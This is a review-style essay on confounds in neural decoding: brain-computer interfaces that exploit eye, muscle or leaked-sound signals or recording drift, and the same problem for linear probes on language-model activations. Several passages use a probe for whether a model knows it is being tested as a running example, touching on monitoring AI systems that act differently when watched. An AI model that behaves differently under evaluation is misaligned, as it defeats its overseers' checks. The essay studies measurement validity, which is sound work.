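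The evidence against the other studies is more circumstantial. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues reported 31% accuracy over all 26 letters when participants could watch their own writing on a screen. The signals that contributed most were high-frequency ones from frontal electrodes, whereas a decoder of hand movements should depend on electrodes nearer the top of the head. McFarland and colleagues applied the same reasoning to users F and G. This makes eye movements a likely source, though nobody seems to have tested them separately here.

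Tripathi and colleagues reached about 45% accuracy in decoding 26 letters in 2024. Ravishankar and colleagues repeated the task with only five electrodes, at the forehead and on the right side of the head, that often pick up eye and shoulder movement, and still reached about 24%, where chance is 3.8%. Some of that accuracy could come from brain activity, because people began to write as soon as the letter appeared, and two of the five electrodes sit far enough back to record some of the brain's response to seeing it. That response would also be a confound, but a different one from eye and shoulder movement.

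Two further studies seem to have recorded each letter in a separate block. EEG drifts over a session, so a decoder can identify a letter by when its signal was recorded. Researchers have long debated the same flaw in studies of vision. Ravishankar and colleagues point to a table of errors in which the decoder mostly confused letters that are neighbors in the alphabet, such as f and g, although one would expect it to confuse letters with similar strokes. If the letters were recorded in alphabetical order, these neighbors were also recorded close together in time. Ravishankar and colleagues assume this order, but it is hard to think of another reason for these errors.

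They then ran their own experiment, in which four people wrote L, V, O or W in shuffled order on a tablet they could not see, while keeping their eyes on a cross. When the start of each movement was known, the best decoder was right 41.3% of the time, where chance is 25%. Without that information, accuracy fell to 32.4%, and for imagined writing it was 28.8%. These figures are far below the 94% on ten characters, but confounds need not account for the whole gap, because the experiments differ in other ways too. For instance, the new one allowed only a second per letter.

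Ravishankar and colleagues analyzed locations themselves to check that this decoder was using brain signals. In one participant, the average signal from an electrode over the motor cortex dipped as expected when the person imagined writing. A salience map, which estimates how much each part of the input influences the decoder's output, also highlighted the area near the midline on the left, as expected for a right-handed writer. This evidence is reassuring but limited, since the map is for one letter in one participant. Like the weights that Haufe and colleagues studied, a salience map may also highlight a channel that the decoder uses only to cancel noise.

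### Sound in recordings of speech

BCIs that turn attempted speech into words or sound often use electrodes placed on or inside the brain, which pick up much less muscle activity than electrodes on the scalp. Their decoders mostly use "high gamma" activity, at roughly 60–200 Hz, which is much the same range as the pitch of the human voice.

Roussel and colleagues (2020), in *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals*, screened recordings from five research centers and found that sound had leaked into the data at three of them. Sound waves seem to shake the cables and connectors, which turn the vibration into a small voltage. The researchers could reproduce the effect with no brain involved. Adding high gamma activity improved a linear decoder's reconstruction of the speech greatly in a heavily contaminated recording but very little in a clean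 one. A decoder trained on the contaminated recording would have relied partly on the sound of the speech, which would be missing in a patient who cannot speak.

Bush, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiation of speech-induced artifacts from physiological high gamma activity in intracranial recordings*, found the same thing in the operating room. Their 29 patients, who had Parkinson's disease and were awake while surgeons implanted brain electrodes, heard groups of three syllables through earphones and repeated them aloud. In many channels, a narrow band of activity rose and fell with the pitch of the patient's voice. It was absent while the patients were listening, so it wasn't a response to hearing speech. A vibration sensor attached to the metal frame around the head recorded the same pattern, as did an input pin on the recording equipment. No electrode was connected to that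 pin, so the pattern there could not have been recorded from the brain.

A scalp-style map would not have caught this contamination, which differs between patients and between neighboring channels with no clear spatial pattern, according to Peterson, Vissani and colleagues (2024) in *A supervised data-driven spatial filter denoising method for speech artifacts*. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* describes a test, developed by Roussel and colleagues, that uses a recording of the sound instead. For each electrode, the test correlates the strength of the sound at every frequency with the strength of the neural signal at every frequency, producing a square table. Leaked sound stays at its own frequency, so it raises the correlations along the table's diagonal, which a brain response to speech would not be particularly expected to do. The test then compares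 the average along the diagonal, between 70 and 150 Hz, with the averages from 10,000 shuffled versions of the table.

Later speech BCIs have used the test. Angrick, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*, built a system that synthesizes speech for a man with the paralyzing disease ALS. Listeners could identify the synthesized words 80% of the time. The researchers found one channel that was probably contaminated, on three days. They also found that the system's speech detector relied mostly on activity from 300 to 100 milliseconds before it registered the start of a word. This looks like good evidence that the detector reads the brain's preparation for speech, because sound can't leak into a cable before anyone has made it. The evidence would be better if they had measured from the start of the actual voice, because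 a detector that reacts late could be using sound that is already there.

Other groups have argued from indirect evidence. *High‐density intracranial recordings reveal a distinct site in anterior dorsal precentral cortex* reports brain activity that followed the speech in a film, and gives three reasons why this was not leaked sound: the activity lagged behind the soundtrack by up to 300 milliseconds, it followed some parts of the film much better than others, and it was at lower frequencies than the contamination Roussel and colleagues had found. The lag is the strongest reason, since a leak would be immediate. The frequency argument is weaker, because the artifact follows the pitch of the voice, which can be as low as 70 Hz. *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* makes a weaker case. The words could not be decoded from electrodes in a second brain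 area, and the paper argues that leaked sound would have reached every channel. But contamination spreads unevenly, so clean channels in one area are weak evidence that channels in another are clean.

### How common the problem is

Decoders have scored well by using signals from muscles, eyes and vibrating cables. In the best-documented cases we know how this happened, but it is much harder to say how often it happens. McFarland and colleagues took five of their seven users in order of arrival but picked the other two from seven years of records to illustrate contamination, so four in seven doesn't estimate how common contamination is. Ravishankar and colleagues were looking for flawed designs, and describe six studies that probably had a confound and two that may not have, without claiming to have covered the field. Three centers out of five is closer to an estimate for leaked sound, but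 five is a small sample. Researchers who check for an artifact and find none are also presumably less likely to publish the result.

In *EMG and EOG artifacts in brain computer interface systems*, Fatourechi, Bashashati and colleagues (2007) reviewed more than 250 BCI papers and found that most did not report whether anyone had considered muscle or eye activity. Song and Sepulveda (2018) give the survey's figures for muscle activity in *A Novel Technique for Selecting EMG-Contaminated EEG Channels*. Of the studies, 67.6% did not mention whether the researchers had removed it, and in another 12.1% they clearly had not. Only about a fifth described any way of dealing with it, and more than half of those did it by hand, which is impossible while a BCI is running. A paper's failure to mention muscle activity doesn't mean that its decoder relied on it, but a reader in 2007 usually had no way to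 find out.

Song and Sepulveda's own analysis comes a little closer to giving a rate. They used a public data set from a BCI competition, in which nine people imagined four kinds of movement, and looked for scalp electrodes whose correlation with electrodes on the face was significantly higher during the imagined movement than in the two seconds before it. All 22 scalp electrodes met this criterion in two people, and none did in another two. The comparison matters because muscle activity that is equally strong in both periods adds noise but can't help a decoder tell them apart. The result applies to decoders that detect whether someone is imagining a movement, but it doesn't show that muscle activity differed between kinds of movement, such as left hand and right hand. Electrodes on the face also pick up some brain activity, so a higher correlation doesn't always indicate muscle activity.

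### Layer and token position in place of a scalp map

In a language model's activations, a confound such as multiple-choice layout can't be identified by scalp location or frequency band, but each activation does have a layer and a token. Keywords are present in the input from the start, whereas the model has to compute an abstract concept. So one might hope that a probe that reads keywords would succeed from the first layer, and that one that reads the concept would succeed only in later layers.

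Probes on early layers do seem to be able to rely on keywords. *What, Where, and How* (2026) trained probes on a Qwen model to recognize 24 programming constructs that have their own keywords, such as "while" and "import". The probes were 97.6% to 99.7% accurate at every one of the 28 layers. High accuracy in a late layer therefore doesn't show that a probe has stopped relying on keywords.

Other surface features also persist into deeper layers. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured how well probes could recover which word a model was processing. Accuracy in English was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and then declined, but the larger text-generating models kept much of it in their deeper layers. For inflection, such as whether a noun is plural, accuracy in English stayed near 0.9 or above in all layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026)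 also found that token identity is easiest to decode in the earliest layers. It declines unevenly after that, and the paper warns against treating depth as a smooth progression from words to meaning. Apparently, there is no layer after which one can assume that the activations no longer carry information about the wording.

The layer at which a probe *first* succeeds might still be informative, but it depends heavily on which token the probe reads. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) trained probes for four concepts, including ambition, on the last token of a text in Llama-3-8B. Accuracy was close to 50% at layer 0, before the model has done any processing, and well above that at all later layers, which the paper takes as evidence that the model infers the concepts. But at layer 0 the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. A probe that only detected a word in the middle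 of the text would also fail there, and would start to work once the model had passed information about that word to the last token, so its accuracy curve would have much the same shape as a concept probe's.

In the same paper, using the average of all the tokens' vectors instead of the last one moved the ambition probe's first success down to layer 0, where it reached 87%. The model has not yet combined any words at that layer, so the 87% can only come from which words the texts contain.

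In practice, there may be no first success to find. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports that probes for 164 constructs had a median accuracy of 0.998 or more on every trained version of a model, and concludes that such scores cannot rank the model's 24 layers. The median was 0.653 even before training, because a network with random weights also passes on some information about its input.

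So the control that exposed users F and G does not carry over to language models. Comparing probes across layers and positions can suggest a confound but can't rule one out. If a probe on averaged layer-0 vectors does nearly as well as a probe deep in the network, the labels can largely be predicted from vocabulary, and the deeper probe could be relying on vocabulary too. If the layer-0 probe fails, a confound could still depend on word order or layout. Averaging over a long text could also dilute a few telling words until the probe misses them.

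Tracing the features that feed a probe might give a better signature of confounding. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds a graph of the internal features that contribute to a probe's direction at each layer. The shape of the graph predicted the probe's accuracy much better than layer depth did, and at layers where the probe was more accurate, a few dominant features accounted for more of the contribution. But a confounded probe can also be accurate, so predicting accuracy doesn't show whether a probe is confounded. The pattern was clearest for toxicity, where the paper suggests that a small number of strongly active features dominate. Those features could represent toxicity or only swear words, and the graph would be concentrated in both cases, so distinguishing them would require examining what the features respond to.

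The checks for leaked sound are a more promising template for language-model probes than the scalp map, because they don't depend on anatomy. Roussel and colleagues' test compares a neural recording with a recording of the confound, and for a language model the whole input text is available to compare against. But sound varies from moment to moment across many frequencies, so a match is hard to explain without leakage, whereas whether a prompt is multiple-choice is a single yes or no. If format and label are correlated in the data, the comparison is only informative among examples that share a label.

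Almost the same timing argument applies to language-model probes. Later tokens cannot affect an activation, so if a probe for "this is a test" scores high several tokens before the word "benchmark" appears, it cannot be responding to that word. This test is stricter than the one based on 300 milliseconds in the speech BCI, because we know exactly when the word arrives. But it rules out only later words, and the probe could still be responding to the prompt's format, which is often apparent from the first line.

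## Comparison with decoders that see only the confound, or no signal

Researchers can train a second decoder on the confound alone to find out how much of the original decoder's score the confound could explain. Ravishankar and colleagues did this when they decoded handwriting from a single eye-movement component. Researchers can also compare a decoder with one that has no usable signal, because its labels are shuffled or its input is noise. This comparison is more common but much less informative about confounds.

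### A remembered grating decoded from gaze

Mostert, Albers and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movement-Related Confounds in Neural Decoding of Visual Working Memory Representations*, set out to track a remembered image in the brain over time. Participants saw a grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) in one of three orientations for about a fifth of a second. They kept it in mind for eight seconds or, on other trials, mentally rotated it by 60, 120 or 180 degrees, and then compared it with a second grating. Meanwhile, 275 sensors around the head recorded the magnetic fields from brain activity (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), and an eye tracker recorded where participants looked.

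On each trial, a classifier assigned a probability to each of the three orientations. When participants only had to remember the grating, it gave the correct orientation a probability of about 37% on average throughout the delay, compared with 33.3% by chance. The effect was small but statistically reliable (p = 0.006). On rotation trials, the probability of the original orientation fell as the delay went on, as would be expected of a memory signal. The signal seemed to come from the back of the brain, where the visual cortex is, and from the front. Earlier studies had linked both areas to visual memory.

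Mostert and colleagues then gave the same kind of classifier only the horizontal and vertical position of the gaze. Much as with the MEG decoder, the probability stayed above chance on memory trials and fell on rotation trials. Participants were told to keep looking at a central dot, but their gaze had shifted slightly along the direction of the stripes, by 0.23 degrees of visual angle on average. The gaze result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.069), so the case against the MEG decoder rests more on the similarity of the two time courses than on the strength of the gaze decoder.

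The researchers had already removed the components of the MEG signal that looked like eye movements, but they describe three ways in which gaze could still have affected the decoder. The removal may have missed some of the magnetic field from the eyeball itself. A shift in gaze also moves the image of the central dot on the retina, which changes activity in visual cortex. The brain areas that control the eyes have their own activity too. The last two are brain signals, so a method that removes only artifacts would leave them in. The location of the signal didn't rule out gaze either, because a decoder using the position of the dot would also point to visual cortex.

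To remedy this, they trained a decoder on "localizer" blocks, which were run between blocks of the memory task. In these blocks, participants watched gratings flash up while looking for a flicker in the central dot. Gaze did not predict the grating's orientation, so the decoder could not learn to use it. When applied to the memory task, this decoder could read the orientation for about a second after the grating appeared, but not throughout the delay as the earlier decoder had.

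This is what we would expect if eye movements had produced the sustained signal. But a localizer decoder learns the brain's response to *seeing* a grating, so it would miss a memory that the brain stores in another form. Mostert and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that their original decoder may have been reading real memory signals. The localizer decoder's weights could also respond to eye movements by chance, though the researchers expect such effects to differ between people and cancel out in the group average.

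### When gaze predicts the label and when it does not

Whether gaze is a confound depends on the task. In *No evidence for confounding orientation-dependent fixational eye movements under baseline conditions*, Thielen, van Lier and van Gerven (2018) repeated a well-known brain-scanning experiment but recorded only the eyes. Fifteen people passively watched gratings in eight orientations. They tried five decoders, including two neural networks, and concluded that none could identify the orientation from the eye data at the group level. However, one decoder had a group-level p-value of 0.026, which many researchers would count as significant, and it performed above chance in two individuals.

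*Evidence for confounding eye movements under attempted fixation and active viewing* (Thielen, Bosch and colleagues, 2019), from the same group, reports an experiment in which 28 people watched the gratings passively in one session. In another, they had to pay attention and press a button whenever the orientation briefly changed by 10 degrees. The gaze decoder's median accuracy was 12.1% in the passive session, where chance was 12.5%, and 19.2% in the active one, where it reached 48.5% for one participant. Leaving out trials with large eye movements could make the effect disappear. The stimuli and the people were nearly the same in both sessions, so failing to decode from gaze on one task is weak evidence that gaze is not a confound on another.

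Researchers can sometimes choose a target that the eyes cannot follow. *A matter of availability* describes an EEG experiment in which people remembered how fine a pattern's stripes were instead of their orientation. Significant EEG decoding ended at 1,180 milliseconds, and gaze predicted fineness only briefly, after 1,400 milliseconds, so eye movements are unlikely to explain the EEG result. In *Decoding the Temporal Dynamics of Covert Spatial Attention Using Multivariate EEG Analysis*, gaze did not predict which side of the screen people were attending to. But *Linking Cognitive Integrity to Working Memory Dynamics in the Aging Human Brain* reports that gaze alone revealed the location people had to remember, in every group of participants.

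Even when gaze predicts the label, the brain decoder may not depend on it. Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023), in *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, used MEG to decode whether people thought that a cloud of moving dots was drifting downward. Gaze predicted this choice in some participants, so the researchers split the 26 participants into two groups of 13 according to how informative their gaze was. If the MEG decoder relied on eye movements, it should have worked better in the group with more informative gaze, but it worked slightly worse there, if anything. This is better evidence than comparing the accuracies of a gaze decoder and a brain decoder, because it tests the brain decoder itself. With only 13 people in each group, though, the test could easily miss a modest contribution from eye movements.

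*Impact of Stimulus Features on the Performance of a Gaze-Independent Brain-Computer Interface* makes a less convincing argument. Users of this BCI shift their attention without moving their eyes. A decoder that used only the eye electrodes was right 63.0% of the time on average, significantly less often than the EEG decoder. The paper argues that the eye electrodes should have done better than the EEG if eye movements had played a substantial role. But an EEG decoder could outperform the eye electrodes by combining eye activity with brain activity. For two participants, the eye electrodes alone gave over 90% accuracy, and it is hard to say how much of their even higher EEG accuracy came from the brain.

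### A floor computed from the text

For a language model, the counterpart of the eye tracker is the input text. Garg trains simple classifiers on surface features of the text, mostly counts of short sequences of characters or words, using the same training examples as the probe. The best classifier's score on new examples is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anyone could reach from the full input. A probe's normalized score is then

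U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

so U is 0 for a probe that does no better than the surface features and 1 for a probe that extracts everything the input offers. A probe below the floor has a negative U.

The ceiling matters because a probe's score can fall when there is less information to find, even if the model's representation is no worse. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task whose floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. When the simulated data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the model was recovering about the same fraction of the available information as before.

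The ceiling is unknown for most language-model probes, so Garg sets it to 1 when re-reading four published lines of work. This can only lower a positive U. But a better text classifier could find more in the same words, so the floors may be too low, which would make U too high. The values in this table are therefore approximate, except for the Othello ceiling, which is actually 1.

| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe | U |
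|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide (R²) | 0.61 | 0.88 and 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City (R²) | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Othello board as black, white or empty (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Othello board as mine, theirs or empty (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
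| A user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 | −0.24 to 0.27 |

The paired scores for places come from Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which Gurnee and Tegmark had found to represent where places are. The spelling of a place's name carries a good deal of information about its location, but worldwide the probes predict location much better than spelling does. They don't in New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number.

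The Othello probes read a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello, where placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to one's own color. Garg's floor is the accuracy of a classifier given a record of who placed each disc and when, but not which discs were flipped. A linear probe for Li and colleagues' original labels (black, white and empty) does worse than this floor. The floor's classifier is nonlinear, and so more flexible than the probe, but a linear classifier given the same record still reaches 0.76, and adding the model's activations does not improve its accuracy.

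Nanda and colleagues had relabeled the discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe gets 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, so the network does represent the flips in a form that a linear probe can read. Since the network and the board are the same in both cases, the black-and-white probe failed because of the choice of labels, not because the model doesn't keep track of the board.

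The result also depends on which surface features go into the floor. With only the square's position and the move number, the floor is 0.62 and the black-and-white probe's U is 0.33. U falls to −0.30 with the full record of placements. Garg recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe's score, or reporting a series of increasingly informative floors.

The baseline a truth probe must beat depends on which statements researchers use for training and testing. Marks and Tegmark's data include statements that one number is larger than another. On these, a classifier that sees only word counts predicts truth with 99% accuracy, so equal accuracy from a probe is little evidence that it decodes truth. When the training data are number comparisons and the test data are translations between Spanish and English, the word-count classifier falls to chance, while the probe still reaches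 97%. This seems to rule out wording as the explanation, but not a property that word counts can't capture, such as the probability the model assigns to a sentence.

One of the less successful transfers, from "larger than" to "smaller than" statements, may reveal more about what a probe uses. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, because the numbers that make one kind of statement true make the other false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 was right only 7% of the time on the same test, when a probe that had learned nothing useful would have been right about half the time. This suggests that the Llama-2 probe had learned much the same cue as the wording classifier, or an equivalent one, such as whether the first number is bigger. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe was right 55% of the time.

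### Why a high floor does not show what the probe uses

The results for Chen and colleagues' user-attribute probes are the least conclusive of the four. These probes read a user's age or education from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, and each probe in the table scores within the margin of error of its floor. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text was bound to contain clues to that attribute. Some of the clues may be in the two models' writing styles. When Garg trained the text classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, the floors fell to between 0.76 and 0.90.

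Still, the probe and the text classifier could reach the same high accuracy in different ways. If a user mentions retiring last year, a classifier that counts words can learn to associate "retiring" with the oldest age group, while a language model might infer that the user is probably over 60. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

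Gaze is purely a confound, because where someone is looking is not part of what they are remembering. The text floor differs from the gaze decoder because the words of a prompt usually carry the target concept too. A high text floor therefore means that the data can't separate the two explanations, and there may be no confound at all. A floor based only on layout and length would be closer to the gaze decoder, since it leaves out the words that express the concept.

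Even a floor based purely on a confound can mislead. In the earlier worked example, the confound N agreed with the target T in 90% of cases, so a decoder that sees only N is right 90% of the time. With a ceiling of 1, the clean probe, which doesn't use N, falls below this floor, with an accuracy of 84% and a U of −0.6. The linear discriminant is above the floor even though it depends heavily on N, with an accuracy of 92% and a U of 0.2.

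Conditional probing, which Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021, fixes part of this. It adds the activations to a decoder that already has the baseline information and measures the improvement, instead of comparing two separate decoders. In the worked example, a decoder that knows N exactly improves from 90% to about 93% when it also gets the activations, so the activations must contain information about T beyond what N provides. In Othello, the improvement over disc placement is 0.18 with the relative labels and about zero with the black-and-white ones. But conditional probing measures what the activations contain, and the original probe may be using something else, so this test would leave the discriminant just as confounded as before.

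Within these limits, the confound-only decoder also works for language models, where it is much easier to use. Mostert and colleagues could check for eye movements only because they had recorded them with an eye tracker during the experiment. Computing a text floor requires only the inputs, the labels and the train-test split, not access to the language model, so anyone can compute one for a published probe years later if these were released.

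### Shuffled labels

The other common comparison is with chance. In a permutation test, researchers randomly shuffle the labels, retrain the decoder and record its score, perhaps a thousand times. If hardly any of the shuffled runs score as high as the run with the original labels, they conclude that the decoder has found a real relationship between the recording and the labels.

A decoder can pass a permutation test by reading only a confound, because shuffling the labels breaks their connection with the confound as well as with the concept. In Thielen and colleagues' active session, the gaze decoder passed the test with 1,000 shuffles in 16 of the 28 participants. It had no brain data, so its success could not be evidence of brain decoding. An EEG or MEG decoder that read only eye movements could pass in the same way, and so could a probe for "this is a test" that detected only multiple-choice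 layout.

Researchers can also compare a difference-of-means probe with random directions in the activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both random labels and random directions, and measures each probe's score relative to the spread of each control, because the two controls differ more in their spread than in their averages. This is a sensible way to judge whether a modest score could be luck, but a direction that represents prompt format would also stand out from random directions.

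A permutation test can deal with a known confound if labels are shuffled only among examples with the same value of the confound, which preserves the confound's relationship with the label. In the worked example, a decoder that reads only N would then be right 90% of the time with both the real and the shuffled labels, so it would fail the test. A decoder that passes must have some information beyond N, though it might still use N for most of its score. The test also needs examples in which the confound and the label disagree. If every test prompt is multiple-choice and every real request is chat, shuffling within each format leaves every label the same.

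### Control tasks

Language-model researchers use their own version of the random-label comparison to address a different concern, that a flexible probe could learn a task by itself and use the activations only to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this with probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, on the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. No rule of grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

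| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with only 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three have nearly the same accuracy on the real task, but the larger network could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words. Hewitt and Liang also used the linear probe to compare two layers of ELMo. The first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate only because word identity is easier to decode from it.

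The control task addresses one confound, word identity, which is a good guide to a word's part of speech, but even for this purpose it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. In language, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible solution is to memorize the vocabulary. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe, which works by prompting the model, had 74% accuracy on a control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If the activations make words easy to identify, they also help with the control task.

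Confounds that need no memorizing are a more serious problem, because a probe that reads only the confound can still have high selectivity. High selectivity therefore does not establish that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property", although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that it indicates this. Suppose layout perfectly separates tests from real requests in a data set, and a linear probe reads only the layout. The probe will be right on every new prompt. If we instead give every prompt a random label, layout no longer helps, and the probe will be right on about half of the new prompts. Its selectivity is 50 points, the most that a two-way classification with balanced labels normally allows, even though it has learned nothing about being tested.

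### Untrained networks

Another baseline is a probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Garg notes that earlier studies found probes can reach high accuracy even on such networks. A probe that scores well on an untrained network must be using something close to the surface of the text, so its accuracy gives a rough baseline for what can be decoded from the text alone. The probes in *Calibrated concept profiles* did far better on the trained network than on the untrained one, so training made the labels easier to decode.

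However, training could also make a confound easier to decode. A model that has learned to answer multiple-choice questions presumably represents their layout much more clearly than a random network does. A probe that reads layout would then improve with training, just as a probe for the intended concept would, so the improvement doesn't distinguish the two probes.

### Noise in place of EEG

The most drastic null comparison replaces the recording with random numbers. Jo, Yang and colleagues used it in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?* (2024) on systems that try to reconstruct the sentence a person is reading from the person's EEG. In these systems, a small network converts the EEG for each word into a form that a pretrained language model can use, and the language model then writes the sentence. Jo and colleagues tested three such systems under all four combinations of training on real EEG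 or noise and testing on real EEG or noise.

Earlier work had evaluated the leading system with "teacher forcing", where the language model receives the correct previous words at every step and only has to supply the next one. With teacher forcing, the system's BLEU-1 score (roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct sentence) was 39.3 when trained and tested on EEG and 39.7 when trained and tested on noise. For one film review, both versions produced the same garbled sentence. Without teacher forcing, the scores fell to 13.7 for EEG and 14.2 for noise. For the same review, the EEG version now produced a sentence about someone's election to Congress.

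In Mostert and colleagues' case, the gaze confound was in the recording, whereas here the score came from the language model and the correct words that the evaluation supplied. Comparing the system with noise exposes this problem but would miss a gaze confound. The people in these data sets were reading naturally, moving their eyes from word to word, so a system that relied on eye activity in the EEG could easily have beaten noise.

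In *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to eight models and again found no significant difference between EEG and noise on the existing data. They then collected new data, in which people silently recalled the same sentences on several days. Instead of generating text, the models had to produce a vector that matched a language model's vector for the sentence. For every model, the correlation was higher with EEG (0.09 to 0.17) than with noise (0.01 to 0.07).

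This suggests that something in the recordings identifies the sentence. The noise baseline needs checking, though, because all eight models' noise scores, given as percentages, match those on the older data to two decimal places. Zhang and colleagues may have reused the older scores, and noise might score differently on the new sentences. Even with a proper baseline, the difference would not show that the models decode language from brain activity. Silent recall could involve small movements of the speech muscles or eyes that differ between sentences, and a model that decoded those movements would also beat noise.

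Replacing the activations with random vectors is rarely an informative test of a linear probe. The probe has no knowledge of language, so its score drops to chance regardless of what it was decoding before. The test would be more useful for a decoder that is itself a language model and describes the activations in words, since it could write something plausible without any signal. If such a decoder did better with real activations than with random vectors, its descriptions would have to depend on the activations, but they could still reflect the layout of the prompt.

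## Experiments that separate the concept from the confound

When a confound and a target concept nearly always occur together, comparing decoders can show only that either one would be enough to predict the label. To find out which one a decoder uses, researchers need data in which one occurs without the other. They can get such data by removing the confound at its source or by changing the experiment so that the confound no longer predicts the label.

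### Recordings from paralyzed volunteers

The surest way to keep muscle activity out of an EEG is to paralyze the muscles. Pope, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings*, describe recordings that their group made from six healthy volunteers, all staff or colleagues. Each volunteer reclined with electrodes all over the scalp and did several tasks, including resting with closed eyes. An injection of a muscle relaxant then paralyzed them for about an hour, and they repeated the tasks on artificial ventilation. Dividing the power of the normal recording by the power of the recording made under paralysis gives the contamination at each electrode and frequency.

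Between 50 and 100 Hz, muscle activity was 5 to 200 times as strong as brain activity over much of the scalp. In the beta band, recordings made without paralysis had about twice the power of those made during paralysis, and the ratio was higher toward the edge of the head. Below 20 Hz there was little difference, which is reassuring for BCIs that use the mu rhythm. But the participants were resting with their heads supported, and someone struggling to steer a cursor could be much tenser.

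Muscle activity is a confound only if it varies with the label, and *Thinking activates EMG in scalp electrical recordings* (2008) found that it does. In 98 people with working muscles, electrical activity on the scalp increased during mental tasks. It was higher for tasks that involved moving the limbs or eyes, but not for harder tasks. In four paralyzed people, the tasks did not significantly change activity between 30 and 100 Hz. A decoder trained on these fast rhythms could therefore distinguish mental work from rest using muscle activity alone, though four people are too few to rule out a small brain response as well.

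Paralysis may also change brain activity. In Pope and colleagues' volunteers, the alpha rhythm (8–13 Hz) at the back of the head was somewhat stronger after the injection than before it. Pope and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were more alert while waiting to be paralyzed and relaxed once it had happened. So even this control may not have compared the same brain state with and without muscle activity.

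### Pictures in blocks and pictures in random order

Drugs can't remove a confound that comes from the experiment's schedule. Ravishankar and colleagues suspected that two handwriting decoders had identified letters from when each letter was recorded. The best-known dispute over this problem is about pictures.

In 2017, Spampinato and colleagues reported that they could use half a second of EEG to identify which of 40 kinds of object a person was looking at, with 82.9% accuracy (chance is 2.5%). Six people each saw 50 pictures of every kind, with all 50 shown consecutively in one 25-second block. The training and test examples came from the same blocks. A decoder could therefore learn how the EEG drifted during the block of panda pictures and recognize other moments from that block, without any information about pandas.

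Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued in *Training on the test set?* that this had happened. They reanalyzed the original recordings and made new ones from one person, who saw the pictures both in blocks and in random order.

| Test | Recordings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original code and labels | Original | 93.7% |
| One millisecond of signal per picture | Original | 92.9% |
| Activity below 14 Hz filtered out | Original | 32.4% |
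| Pictures in random order, correct labels | New | 0.7% to 3.4% |
| Pictures in random order, one false label per block | New | Nearly perfect without filtering |

In the false-label test, Li and colleagues gave each block of randomly mixed pictures a single made-up label. A decoder could still predict the label, so drift was enough for a very high score in these recordings. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) even reached 88.8% on recordings from watermelons that they had labeled in the same block layout (*Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*).

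These results show what drift can do, but not how much it affected the original study. The filtering test is better evidence of that because it used the original recordings. It suggests that most of the accuracy depended on slow activity, though the 32% that remained after filtering is still far above chance. Li and colleagues also report that accuracy on the original recordings fell to chance when the test examples came from blocks that were not used to train the decoder. But each person had seen each kind of object in only one block, so the only way to hold out a block was to hold out the whole person. A decoder may fail on a new person just because people's brains and heads differ.

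The original team replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that they had mistakenly used unfiltered recordings and that drift had inflated the score. After filtering, their best decoder still reached 48.8%. They also tested their decoders on the ten seconds of blank screen between blocks. A decoder that relies on drift should assign a blank stretch to the block just before or just after it. Theirs did so 3.8% to 9.1% of the time; chance was 5%.

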